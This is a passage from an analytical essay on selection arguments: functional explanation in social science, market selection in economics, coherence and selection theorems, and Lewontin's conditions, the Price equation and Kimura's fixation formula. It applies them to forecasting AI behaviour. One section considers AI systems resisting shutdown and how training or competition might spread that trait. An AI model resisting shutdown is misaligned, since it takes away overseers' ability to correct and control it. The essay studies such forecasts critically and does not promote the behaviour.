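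Cohen could answer that every causal law faces this problem and that researchers know how to deal with it. If they compare only villages with dangerous water, 32 of the 40 where rituals would calm the crew have them, as do 8 of the 10 where rituals wouldn't, so the difference disappears. This is a good answer if the researchers know to hold danger constant. Without some idea of the mechanism, they may not think to do so, or they may have dozens of possible common causes and too few villages to separate them.

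Elster also argued that biologists who discover a useful trait have reason to suspect selection because they have a well-supported general theory. Social scientists have no comparable theory about customs, so they can infer much less from a custom's benefits about why it exists.

Before Darwin, many naturalists attributed useful traits to a divine designer. They were right that giraffes had long necks because long necks were useful, but wrong about how that usefulness produced them. A designer could equip a species for a new island at once, whereas natural selection needs suitable variants and many generations. A forecaster who knew only the consequence law couldn't tell whether to expect immediate or gradual adaptation.

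Marxists had a similar difficulty predicting communism. We can predict that an acorn will become an oak because people have watched many acorns grow, but nobody has watched many societies pass from capitalism to communism. Wright says Cohen wanted a theory that could predict future societies from the laws governing earlier transitions, which Wright thinks is probably impossible.

### Persistence and resilience

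Harold Kincaid, a philosopher of social science, defended functional explanations from 1990 onwards by reducing them to two causal claims: A causes B, and A persists because it causes B. Researchers can test the claim about persistence without tracing every step. For example, they could follow fishing villages over several decades and check whether rituals last longer where they calm the crews, after allowing for danger and other likely causes. Medicine often works this way. Doctors knew aspirin relieved pain long before John Vane explained how in 1971.

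Such a study would provide better evidence than a single survey because it would show that the calming effect came before the difference in persistence. It still might not show whether crews learned from their own experience or copied their neighbours, which would matter for predicting what would happen if the villages lost contact with one another.

Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, requires even less history. He separates why a pattern emerged, or has lasted so far, from why it is robust. In earlier work he used the term "virtual selection" for selection that would act if something disturbed the pattern. He compared these standby causes to posts on either side of a rolling ball. If the ball never touches them, the posts don't explain why it has gone straight so far, but they explain why it would stay on course if someone pushed it.

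Suppose some shopkeepers are polite from habit and never think about profit. If one became rude, customers would leave, and the loss would either give the shopkeeper a reason to be polite again or put the shop out of business. Politeness is resilient because it is profitable, even if no shopkeeper has ever been rude. Pettit argues that economists rely on this kind of explanation when they explain behaviour by self-interest, even though people rarely calculate what they will gain. If we accept it in economics, he says, we can't dismiss functional explanations just because nobody can point to a mechanism that has already acted.

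Pettit's argument removes the need to show that selection has happened, but we still need evidence that it would happen, for example that customers would leave a rude shopkeeper. Virtual selection can support a forecast that a trait, once common, will be hard to get rid of, but it can't support a forecast that a new trait will appear, because it doesn't explain how a pattern began.

### How careless methods could spread in science

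Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, use an explicit feedback mechanism to explain why poor research methods spread and persist despite decades of criticism from statisticians. They argue that universities reward scientists who publish a lot, and that careless methods produce more publishable results. Labs with careless methods therefore place more of their students in jobs, and the students take the methods with them. Scientists elsewhere also copy successful labs. The methods can spread in these ways without anyone cheating or noticing that it is happening.

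To check that this reasoning works, Smaldino and McElreath simulate 100 labs. Each lab has a level of effort e, between 1 and 100, and a power W, which is the probability that it gets a positive result when it tests a true hypothesis. Careful labs work more slowly. In each round, a lab starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.

When the lab tests a false hypothesis, it still gets a positive result with probability

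α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. All the labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which makes their false-positive rate 5%.

These formulas imply a large advantage for careless labs. The table shows what a lab would publish on average in 100 rounds if its power stayed at 0.8 and it tested only new hypotheses.

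| Effort | False-positive rate | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 10 | 27% | 6.4 | 19.2 | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. It even publishes more true findings, because it runs more studies, but readers would have to separate these from 60 false ones.

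In the simulation, labs earn points for what they publish, and new labs replace old ones. Each new lab copies the methods of an existing lab, with occasional small random changes, and labs with more points are more likely to be copied. As the simulation ran, methods got worse and a larger share of published findings were false.

Smaldino and McElreath also let labs repeat one another's studies. A lab gained 1 point for a new finding and lost 100 if another lab failed to replicate it. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With those values, publishing false findings still gains a lab points on average if fewer than about one in a hundred of them leads to a failed replication. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that researchers have tried to replicate less than 1% of all studies in psychology. In ZNetwork's *The inevitable evolution of bad science*, Smaldino gives the same basic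 reason for the simulation's result, that labs produce far more findings than anyone can replicate.

The simulated labs meet Elster's conditions. Low effort benefits a lab by increasing its publications, no one intends or recognises this effect, and the extra publications lead to new labs with the same habits. But low effort harms science as a whole. Malinowski and Radcliffe-Brown looked for ways in which customs benefited whole societies, whereas a selection mechanism can spread a trait that helps those who have it and harms their community.

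Evidence that the same loop operates in real science is less complete. Job candidates certainly compete on publications. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a real effect. Average power was only 0.24 for the small effects common in social science, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times in four. Power showed no sign of increasing between 1960 and 2011, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a much-cited warning about low power in 1962.

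These figures show that low power persisted, but not that it persisted because it helped careers. Power would also have stayed low through inertia, or if scientists had deliberately run cheap studies to get ahead. Smaldino and McElreath suspect a mixture of selection and deliberate choice, but concede that the evidence can't settle the matter. A study of the kind Kincaid recommends would follow labs for years and check whether those that ran low-powered studies trained more of the next generation's lab heads.

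Another of their observations is harder to attribute to inertia. The statistical misunderstandings that are common among psychologists seem to make positive results more likely, while misunderstandings that damage careers are much rarer. If psychologists were simply bad at statistics, we might expect both kinds of mistake to be common.

Hempel's problem of functional equivalents applies here too. A scientist can get more positive results by using small samples, by trying many analyses and reporting the best, or by inventing a hypothesis after seeing the data. Pressure to publish doesn't determine which of these practices will spread. The simulation predicts a decline in effort partly because Smaldino and McElreath made low effort the main route to more publications.

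The prediction also depends on how institutions respond. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) identify two changes that could counter the process even while universities still reward sheer output.

### What a forecast would have to show

Suppose someone predicts that AI systems will increasingly resist shutdown because resistance helps them last. Elster would ask how one system's resistance causes people, or some process, to keep or copy the trait. Keeping a single copy running isn't enough, because that doesn't change the weights. A feedback loop might exist if resisting shutdown helped a model finish its tasks during training and the algorithm reinforced the behaviour that led to finishing them, or if resistant systems helped their makers win customers from rivals. The forecaster would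 need evidence for one of these paths.

Cohen would accept the forecast even without a known mechanism if a consequence law had enough support. For that support, he would want to compare many lines of models, some in which resistance would have prolonged a model's use and some in which it would have made no difference, and to find resistance more often in the first group. Capability is an obvious confounder, since more capable models might be both better at resisting and more popular with customers. Researchers would therefore have to compare models of similar capability, which would be difficult because only a few companies make the leading ones.

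Kincaid's test would use successive versions of a model. If resistance to shutdown helped one version stay in service or become the basis for the next, researchers should be able to detect that advantage even if they couldn't explain every step. Pettit's approach suggests that developers could train a model to accept shutdown, continue its ordinary training on other tasks, and see whether resistance came back. If it did, this would be evidence that the trait is resilient under that kind of training, but they would still have to explain how it first arose.

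Hempel would add that the forecaster has to explain why resistance would spread rather than another way of keeping a service running, such as backups.

The disagreement between Elster and Cohen matters more for long-term forecasts than for short-term ones. If developers keep training and choosing models as they do now, a well-tested regularity might be enough to predict the next few versions. Over a longer period, the people who decide which systems to keep may change their methods or hand the decision to AI systems. Unless we knew what had produced the regularity, we couldn't infer from past cases whether it would survive such a change.

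## Does competition remove irrational agents?

The example of bakers whose pricing rule spreads because it is profitable is a simple version of an argument that economists have used since 1950. Standard economic models assume that firms maximise profit, but real managers often rely on habit or guesswork. Some economists answered that this doesn't matter, because competition drives out firms that fail to maximise profit and the rest behave as if they maximised it. Later economists expressed this argument mathematically and worked out which assumptions it needs. Alignment researchers use a similar argument to predict how advanced AI systems will make decisions.

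### Success without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will soon be, even though the travellers know nothing. If the petrol then moves to another road, the traffic moves too, without any traveller changing route, because those stranded on that road can set off again.

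Alchian thought economists could make predictions about firms in the same way. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says in a survey that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average firm will come to use fewer workers. In Alchian's scheme, imitation takes the place of heredity, because firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. They copy imperfectly, and some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements.

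He argued that a firm needs some profit to survive, but not the most possible. It only has to do better than its competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. Selection also can't produce the best policy if no firm has tried it.

Alchian also warned against inferring skill from long survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, about ten would remain after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and we can't tell without knowing how many firms started.

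In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that firms behave as if they maximised their expected returns, whether their managers act from calculation, habit or chance. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he had calculated all the angles, since otherwise he wouldn't be an expert. He wrote that a firm "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand" when it happens to act as a maximiser would, and otherwise tends to lose resources. On this view, economists can assume profit maximisation without studying how managers decide.

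### Winter's conditions

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his 1964 doctoral thesis. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that the results of his simple industry models depended on assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes the thesis as an attempt to identify when selection could favour maximisers.

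An invented industry shows what is at stake. Half its output comes from firms with pricing rule X, which grow by 10% a year, and half from firms with rule Y, which shrink by 10% a year. After ten years, firms with rule X produce about 88% of the output. Winter's objections amount to three conditions for a result like this:

- Firms must keep the profitable behaviour. If every firm chose its rule afresh each year by tossing a coin, last year's winners would be no likelier than anyone else to choose X this year, and X's share would stay near half. Friedman allowed for behaviour that results from chance, but lucky choices don't accumulate unless firms repeat them.
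- Profitable firms must grow and losers must shrink. If the owners of the X firms spend their profits, and the owners of the Y firms cover their losses from other income, the shares don't change.
- The environment must last. If conditions change after five years so that Y firms grow and X firms shrink, X's share rises to about 73% and is back at half by the tenth year.

Selection can change the environment. Richard Nelson and Winter pointed out in 1982 that the ranking of rules by profit may depend on market conditions, and those conditions depend on which firms have grown. In Blume and Easley's model (*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, 2002), firms can expand only by reinvesting their earnings. As the most profitable firms expand, their added output lowers the price of what they sell, which can make a different technology more profitable.

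Under fairly general conditions, only profit maximisers keep any capital in this model in the long run. But prices may keep cycling or fluctuating chaotically, and resources may go to waste. An economist who assumed from the start that every firm maximised profit and that the market had settled could therefore correctly predict which kind of firm survives but be wrong about prices and efficiency. Tjalling Koopmans raised a related objection in 1957, arguing that if selection is our reason for believing in profit maximisation, we should build our theory on the selection process itself.

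Friedman's defenders might expect lenders and investors to remove the remaining badly run firms by refusing to fund them. Blume and Easley reply that if every investor had accurate expectations, badly run firms would never get any money, so competition would have nothing to remove. If some investors are mistaken, they may keep such firms going until their own money runs out, so whether the firms disappear depends on whether the market also removes those investors.

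### A favourable bet

Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds, as often as she likes, on a coin that lands in her favour 60% of the time. Each dollar she stakes brings back $1.20 on average, so she maximises her expected wealth by staking everything in every round. If she starts with $100, her expected wealth after 20 rounds is $3,834. But she loses everything unless she wins all 20 rounds, which has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. The average is high because she ends up with about $105 million in that one case in 27,000.

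If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Her long-run growth rate depends on the average logarithm of these multipliers:

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is highest when f is 0.2, which gives growth of about 2% a round. The table compares several stakes. The last column shows the result of 12 wins and 8 losses, the most likely split.

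| Share staked | Expected wealth after 20 rounds | Wealth after 12 wins and 8 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $149 | $135 |
| 20% | $219 | $150 |
| 40% | $466 | $95 |
| 100% | $3,834 | $0 |

Expected wealth rises with the stake, but the most likely result gets worse as the stake rises above 20%. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to stake the fraction of one's wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run.

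The selection method also affects which gamblers survive. Suppose a million gamblers stake everything and another million stake 20%, each with a separate coin. After 20 rounds, about 37 of the first million still have money, with $105 million each. The most anyone in the second million could have is $3,834. An investment fund that hired the richest gamblers at this point would hire only reckless ones. If it waited until round 40, every reckless gambler would almost certainly be broke.

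Both kinds of gambler can be consistent. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each outcome a value, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The reckless gambler measures utility in dollars, while the cautious one acts as if her utility were the logarithm of her wealth. Selection over many rounds therefore removes the reckless gambler and keeps the cautious one, although both maximise expected utility.

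Firms can face the same conflict between high expected profit and survival. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a result that Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner published in 1999. A firm that maximises the expected value of the dividends it pays its owners, giving less weight to later ones, will keep only a limited reserve and pay out the rest. Eventually a run of losses will exhaust that reserve. The firms most likely to survive are more cautious with their money than their owners would like.

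### When accurate traders take over

The odds in a financial market depend on what other traders buy, whereas the odds in a casino are fixed. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) analyses a simple market in which either event A or event B happens in each period. One security pays $1 if A happens, and another pays $1 if B happens. Traders with logarithmic utility divide their savings between the securities according to how likely they think each event is.

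Suppose A has a 60% chance each time. Ann believes this, but Bob thinks the chance is 50%. They start with equal wealth and save at the same rate. The price of the A security is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 55 cents. Each A multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each B multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. These are the same multipliers as for the gambler who stakes 20%, so the ratio typically grows by about 2% a period. That gives Ann about 88% of the wealth after 100 periods and 98% after 200, and the price approaches the correct 60 cents.

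The market price is no more accurate than the belief of the best-informed trader. If nobody had the right belief, the trader whose belief was closest to the truth would end up with nearly all the wealth, and the price would settle at the wrong level.

Patience matters too. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

s = ln β − I.

Here β is the trader's discount factor, how much she values consumption next period compared with this one, and I measures how far her beliefs are from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest one in the market eventually loses everything. Bob's mistake gives him an I of about 0.02, while Ann's is zero. If Ann's discount factor is 0.95 and Bob's is 0.98, his index is about −0.04 and hers about −0.05. Bob saves more and ends up with all the wealth, so the price converges to 50 cents.

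In an earlier paper (1992), Blume and Easley compared traders who all saved at the same rate. In their model, anyone who maximised the expected logarithm of their next-period wealth would eventually own everything. But if nobody follows this rule, the traders who get richest may not be the ones who predict best, as Sandroni points out in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000).

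Sandroni then studied a market in which traders decide how much to save as well as what to buy. He found that if they are equally patient and some have accurate beliefs, only those with accurate beliefs survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to a wide class of economies in which total resources stay within fixed limits and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. In these economies, attitudes to risk no longer affect who survives. Among traders who learn by Bayes's rule, those who considered the truth possible from the start have an advantage, especially if they have fewer unknown quantities to estimate.

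The reason is easiest to see if the future is endless. Bob is certain that A will happen half the time in the long run, so he regards any history in which it happens 60% of the time as impossible. He is happy to sell Ann everything he would have consumed in such histories, in return for what she would have consumed in histories where A happens half the time. Each thinks the other has given away something valuable for nothing. Ann is right that A happens 60% of the time, so Bob ends up with nothing.

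The argument depends on traders being able to make all those trades. When markets are incomplete, Blume and Easley show that mistaken traders can survive while accurate ones disappear. For example, if some people are too optimistic about an asset, they may push its price so high that accurate traders see little point in saving and spend more now instead. This is the right choice given the price, but it shrinks the accurate traders' share of wealth until it is negligible.

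Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) prove in *Market Selection* that markets remove inaccurate forecasters if either people's resources or their aversion to risk stays within bounds, but that the result doesn't extend much beyond those cases. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that attitudes to risk matter again when there are so many traders that each has a negligible share of the economy. One trader's consumption can then grow without limit, even though total consumption can't.

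### Noise traders

In 1990, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that noise traders, people who trade on mistaken beliefs, can earn higher expected returns than rational investors because their mistakes lead them to take more risk. Blume and Easley observe that this doesn't settle whether noise traders survive. For example, a gambler who repeatedly stakes everything on favourable bets maximises his expected return but is likely to go broke eventually.

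In 1991 the same four economists argued that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market. But in their model the traders' actions don't affect prices, so Blume and Easley object that the traders aren't really trading with one another. If overconfident traders held most of the wealth in a real market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and a rational trader could profit by betting against them. The rational trader would still need a way to place that bet and enough money to wait for it to pay off.

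### From exploitable agents to expected utility

The corresponding argument about AI starts with agents that someone can exploit. Suppose an AI system that bets on its owner's behalf assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 60% probability to no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It will then have spent $1.20 and will get back $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

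Coherence theorems generalise the example. According to these theorems, an agent either acts as if it had consistent probabilities and maximised expected utility, or follows a strategy when another would do at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. The survival argument built on this is that exploitable agents lose out, so advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. Tarsney doubts this argument.

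Economics gives some grounds for that doubt. The reckless gambler is coherent, and so are the accurate traders who disappear from incomplete markets. Blume and Easley's survey also describes markets in which rational investors lose their money to traders whose rules no rational investor would choose.

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed studying such forecasts systematically. He uses "selection theorem" for a result that identifies what kinds of agent natural selection, machine-learning training or the pursuit of profit will favour across a broad class of environments. He wants to know what agents' goals and beliefs look like, how they interact, and how they relate to the physical system that contains them. He counts the coherence theorems and the Kelly rule as early examples, and he hopes that better theorems will help researchers understand human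 values and the goals that training produces by accident.

A selection theorem, as Wentworth defines it, doesn't have to describe any selection. The coherence theorems show only that one strategy beats another, and the reader has to assume that something will favour the better one. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, distinguishes between the selection mechanism and the selection criterion that such a theorem might supply. A mechanism is a process that keeps some agents and removes others, such as natural selection or training. A criterion only specifies which agents would be kept, such as those against which no one can make a Dutch book. Every mechanism implies a criterion, but a criterion doesn't imply that any mechanism exists. Elster was asking for a mechanism when he demanded a feedback loop.

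### Where the exploiter has to be

The coherence theorems also assume an environment with bets that expose every inconsistency, because otherwise they couldn't prove that every inconsistency leads to a loss. Shimi notes that assuming more situations makes a theorem easier to prove but harder to apply.

For the betting system's inconsistency to affect what later systems are like, several things have to happen in the real world:

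1. Someone, or something, has to offer it both tickets.
2. The loss has to be large compared with other differences between systems. If the system loses 20 cents a day but earns its owner $1,000, it will still beat a perfectly consistent rival that earns $900.
3. The loss has to make people, or a training process, less likely to keep the system or copy it.
4. The replacement has to be more coherent in general. A developer might just add a rule against buying both tickets, which would prevent the loss and leave every other inconsistency in place.

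The last step raises Hempel's problem of functional equivalents again. A system can avoid exploitation by having consistent beliefs, but also by refusing to bet with strangers or by asking its owner before spending money.

Defenders of coherence arguments have a good answer to the first step: an agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources without a bookmaker to exploit it. A delivery robot that prefers depot A to B, B to C, and C to A could drive in circles until its battery ran out. A robot with consistent preferences would do more with the same battery. Rohin Shah, a researcher known for criticising coherence arguments, accepts a version of this. In the discussion below *Selection Theorems*, he says that evolution selects against agents that lose resources for no gain, and that machine-learning training probably does too.

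This answer explains how waste could be removed, but only waste that training or competition penalises. Training would not penalise an inconsistency that appears only in situations that never arose in it. Consistency may also have disadvantages. If checking every choice against every other takes computing time, a system with a rough rule that occasionally wastes a little power might outcompete one that makes every check.

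Shah adds that coherence arguments need a further assumption, for example that the agent values something like money only as a means to other things. Without such an assumption, an observer can't tell whether a robot that drains its battery driving in circles is wasting energy or doing what it likes.

The theorems also tend to assume that an agent's choices don't depend on its own internal state, such as a memory of what it has already chosen. A system might instead have two parts that must both agree to any trade. If one part prefers A to B and the other prefers B to A, the system keeps whichever it starts with. An agent with a single utility function could refuse both swaps only if it valued A and B equally, and it would then trade B for a slightly improved A. The two-part system would still refuse that trade. Nobody can exploit it, because it never accepts a trade that both parts dislike.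 Wentworth has a more general result in which agents with internal state act on several utility functions at once.

He agrees that existing coherence theorems make unrealistic assumptions, and he thinks this is the main reason they fail to describe real agents, especially humans. He proposes looking for better theorems rather than concluding that selection leaves agents' decisions unconstrained. The market results support him on this, because Blume and Easley found conditions under which agents with accurate beliefs win, and those conditions are specific enough to check whether a particular market meets them.

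A coherence theorem has the same limitation as Friedman's "as if", even if its assumptions hold. It describes what an agent does in the situations it covers, but not how the agent does it or what it wants. An agent that maximises expected utility could want to stay on, be switched off or drive in circles. Shimi points out that existing selection theorems constrain only behaviour, whereas Wentworth hopes to learn about internal structure too. That structure matters most when the environment changes. We can predict a billiard player's shots on an ordinary table by treating him as if he calculated the angles, but to predict his shots on a round table we would need to know how he actually chooses them.

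## What natural selection requires

Winter's conditions for firms have counterparts in biology. Just as a profitable pricing rule spreads only if firms keep it and the firms that use it grow, a useful trait spreads through a species only if offspring inherit it and the organisms that have it leave more offspring than others do. Anyone who predicts AI behaviour from natural selection relies on these requirements, which biologists and philosophers have tried for decades to state exactly.

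### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote the best-known statement. In 1970 he reduced Darwin's theory to three principles, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, examines in detail:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differences in success: individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
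3. Heredity: parents that contribute more than others to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too.

Lewontin concluded that while these principles hold, "a population will undergo evolutionary change". He didn't mention genes or even living things in his list, so Hendrycks could apply it to AI systems.

Lewontin later changed the third principle so that it only required offspring to inherit the trait, not its advantage. Suppose tall people have more children than short people in one generation, and the children inherit their parents' height. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects how many children people have.

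Godfrey-Smith points out that offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of their parents' generation, so heredity doesn't require accurate copying. He also sees no theoretically important difference between natural and artificial selection. Dogs that a kennel breeds for docility meet the conditions for natural selection, even though people chose the trait that spreads.

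The later version measures success by the number of offspring, which can be misleading. Suppose type A cells split in two after one day and type B cells after two. Both types are equally successful by this measure, because every cell leaves two offspring. But if we start with one cell of each, after ten days there will be 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B. Godfrey-Smith therefore prefers to measure reproduction per unit of time.

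### When the conditions hold and the trait doesn't spread

Godfrey-Smith also collects cases in which a population meets all three conditions and still doesn't change. In one, from the philosopher Robert Brandon, rich parents have more children than poor parents, and their children are richer than poor parents' children. But children tend to be somewhat poorer than their own parents. In Godfrey-Smith's numerical version, if one parent is a unit richer than another, her children are expected to be 0.74 units richer than the other's, so wealth is strongly heritable. The rich parents' extra children raise average wealth, but the loss between generations lowers it by the same amount, so the average doesn't change.

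In another case, three parents are short and three are tall. The short parents and two of the tall ones have one child each, who is as tall as the parent. The third tall parent has seven children, four tall and three short. Tall parents have more children on average than short parents do, and their children are taller on average. Yet six of the twelve children are tall, the same proportion as among the parents. The parent with the most children passed on height least reliably. Something similar could happen with AI models if developers made the largest changes to their most popular ones.

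Selection can also favour the middle of a range. If plants of medium height do best but keep producing some short and some tall offspring, each generation may look just like the last.

Lewontin's wording is also too broad, because a trait can spread by accident. The individuals that have it may happen to leave more offspring for unrelated reasons. Variation, differences in success and heredity are then all present, even though the trait did not contribute to the success. Godfrey-Smith therefore requires that the trait help cause the difference in reproduction. This also rules out by-products, which spread only because they accompany a useful trait.

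His repaired recipe applies to a population in which each generation replaces the previous one all at once. A trait evolves by natural selection if individuals vary in it, if those with more of it tend to have more offspring, partly because of what the trait does, and if offspring inherit it without a bias in either direction. He thinks a simple recipe like this can predict change only in idealised cases, and that a description general enough to cover all cases of natural selection won't tell us when change will happen. A survival argument is a prediction, so it needs a recipe, and the forecaster has to check that the idealisations are close enough to the truth.

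### More and less Darwinian populations

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith treated being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He placed populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. Boudry and Friederich describe these among them:

- Fidelity. Copying has to be accurate enough to preserve useful traits, but not so perfect that nothing new appears. In organisms whose cells have nuclei, usually no more than about one error survives for every ten billion letters of DNA copied.
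- Supply of variation. Mutation and sex keep producing new variants in most species. Most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so selection among their copies has nothing to work on.
- Smoothness. In some populations a small change in a trait makes a small difference to fitness, so improvement can proceed in small steps. In others a small change can be disastrous, and a better design may be out of reach because every route to it passes through worse ones.
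- Dependence on intrinsic features. Success may depend on an individual's own characteristics or on luck and location.
- Reproductive specialisation. In animals, only eggs and sperm pass genes to the next generation. Slime moulds have no such clear division of labour.

Some cases are marginal because reproduction is hard to identify. Empires, for example, compete and grow at different rates but don't have clearly defined offspring.

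Boudry and Friederich add that it matters whether traits pass only from parent to offspring or also between lineages. In the typical Darwinian case, individuals inherit their traits from one or two parents, and lines of descent form a branching tree. But bacteria also pick up genes from their neighbours, and companies borrow ideas from competitors. The more this happens, the less a useful trait benefits the lineage where it arose, because rival lineages soon have it too. Boudry and Friederich also think it matters how far intelligent agents direct the process, and this point is central to their doubts about Hendrycks's argument.

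The framework doesn't combine these dimensions into a score, and we can't use it to work out how far a population can be from the typical case before selection stops producing complex adaptations. It does show why meeting Lewontin's conditions isn't enough to support an analogy with wild animals. Two populations could both meet them even if one had accurate copying and improved in small steps, while the other changed mostly by chance.

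### The Price equation

In the cases of both wealth and height, selection favoured a trait, but imperfect inheritance cancelled the gain. An equation that George Price published in 1970 adds these two effects together.

In a population of agents, let z be 1 for an agent that has some trait and 0 for one that doesn't. The average of z, written z̄, is the share of agents with the trait. Let w be the number of copies an agent leaves divided by the average number, so that the average of w is 1. Let Δz be how much the average z of an agent's copies differs from its own z.

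An agent with twice as many copies counts for twice as much in the next generation. If E means the average over all the original agents, the trait's new share is

E[w(z + Δz)] = E(wz) + E(wΔz).

The covariance of w and z measures how far agents with the trait leave more copies than others. By definition it is E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which here is just E(wz) − z̄, because the average of w is 1. Subtracting the old share, z̄, from the new one gives the Price equation:

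Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The left-hand side is the change in the trait's share. The covariance is the change due to selection, and the last term is the change due to imperfect copying, weighted by how many copies each agent leaves.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 agents have a trait and leave 1.5 copies each, while the other 80 leave one each. The next generation has 30 + 80 = 110 agents. If every copy keeps the trait, 30 of the 110 have it, and its share rises from 20% to 27.3%. The covariance is 0.073, and the copying term is zero.

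Now suppose only 60% of the copies keep the trait, perhaps because developers' retraining removes it from the rest. Then only 18 of the 110 have it, so its share falls to 16.4%. Selection still adds 7.3 percentage points, but losses in copying subtract 10.9.

All of Lewontin's conditions hold in this example. The agents vary, those with the trait leave more copies, and their copies are much more likely to have the trait than other agents' copies are. But the trait would still decline, so a forecaster who checked only those conditions would wrongly expect it to spread.

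For the trait's share to stay at 20%, 22 of the 110 new agents must have it, so 22 of the 30 copies, or 73.3%, must keep it. This break-even rate rises as the trait becomes more common, because agents with the trait then compete mostly with one another. If 90% of copies keep the trait, its share grows to 70% and stops there. If fewer than two-thirds keep it, it eventually disappears, however common it was at the start.

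That assumes no copy gains the trait if its original lacked it. If 5% of the copies of the other 80 agents gained it, four more agents would have the trait, which would exactly offset the losses at 60% retention and keep the share at 20%. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often copies gain a trait as well as how often they lose it.

There is more than one way to divide the change between selection and inheritance. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers to compare w with the traits of an agent's copies rather than the agent's own traits. In the example with 60% retention, selection then contributes +4.4 points and inheritance −8, for the same total of −3.6. The results differ because some of the losses happen in extra copies that wouldn't exist without selection. Okasha's method counts those losses under selection, while the other method counts them under inheritance. Godfrey-Smith thinks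 neither method is better in principle. The amount of change due to selection therefore depends on which method is used.

The Price equation also doesn't explain why some agents left more copies. The covariance would be the same if the 20 agents with the trait left more copies only because they happened to be running in a data centre that expanded. The equation describes a change from one generation to the next, so anyone who uses it for a longer forecast has to explain why the rates of copying and retention will stay the same.

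### Chance and the number of lineages

Even a trait that is useful and carries over perfectly can disappear by chance, especially when it is new and only one agent has it. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out the probability that a new variant eventually takes over the whole population. For organisms with one copy of each gene, his result becomes

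u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)),

where N is the number of individuals and s is the variant's advantage. If s is 0.05, individuals with the variant leave 5% more offspring on average. A neutral variant has a probability of 1/N, since every individual is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole later population.

| Individuals | 5% advantage | Neutral | 5% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
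| 10 | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

In a population of ten, one individual with a 5% advantage has about a 15% chance of taking over, not much better than the 10% it would have with no advantage. The 15% is rough because it comes from Kimura's method, which is an approximation for large populations. In a slightly different model, where individuals are replaced one at a time, the chance is about 12%.

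The same numbers affect what we can infer when a variant takes over. Suppose equal numbers of helpful, neutral and harmful variants arise, with the advantages and disadvantages in the table. In populations of 100, about 90% of the variants that take over are helpful, but in populations of ten, slightly fewer than half are. If there were only ten lines of AI models and they all ended up with the same trait, that alone would be weak evidence that the trait had helped.

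If a company runs a million identical copies of a model and replaces them all together, we should count them as closer to one individual than to a million. Chance matters less when the advantage is large. Even in a population of ten, a variant that leaves 50% more offspring takes over roughly 60% of the time. A forecast about a few competing lineages therefore needs evidence of a large advantage, while a small advantage might be enough among thousands.

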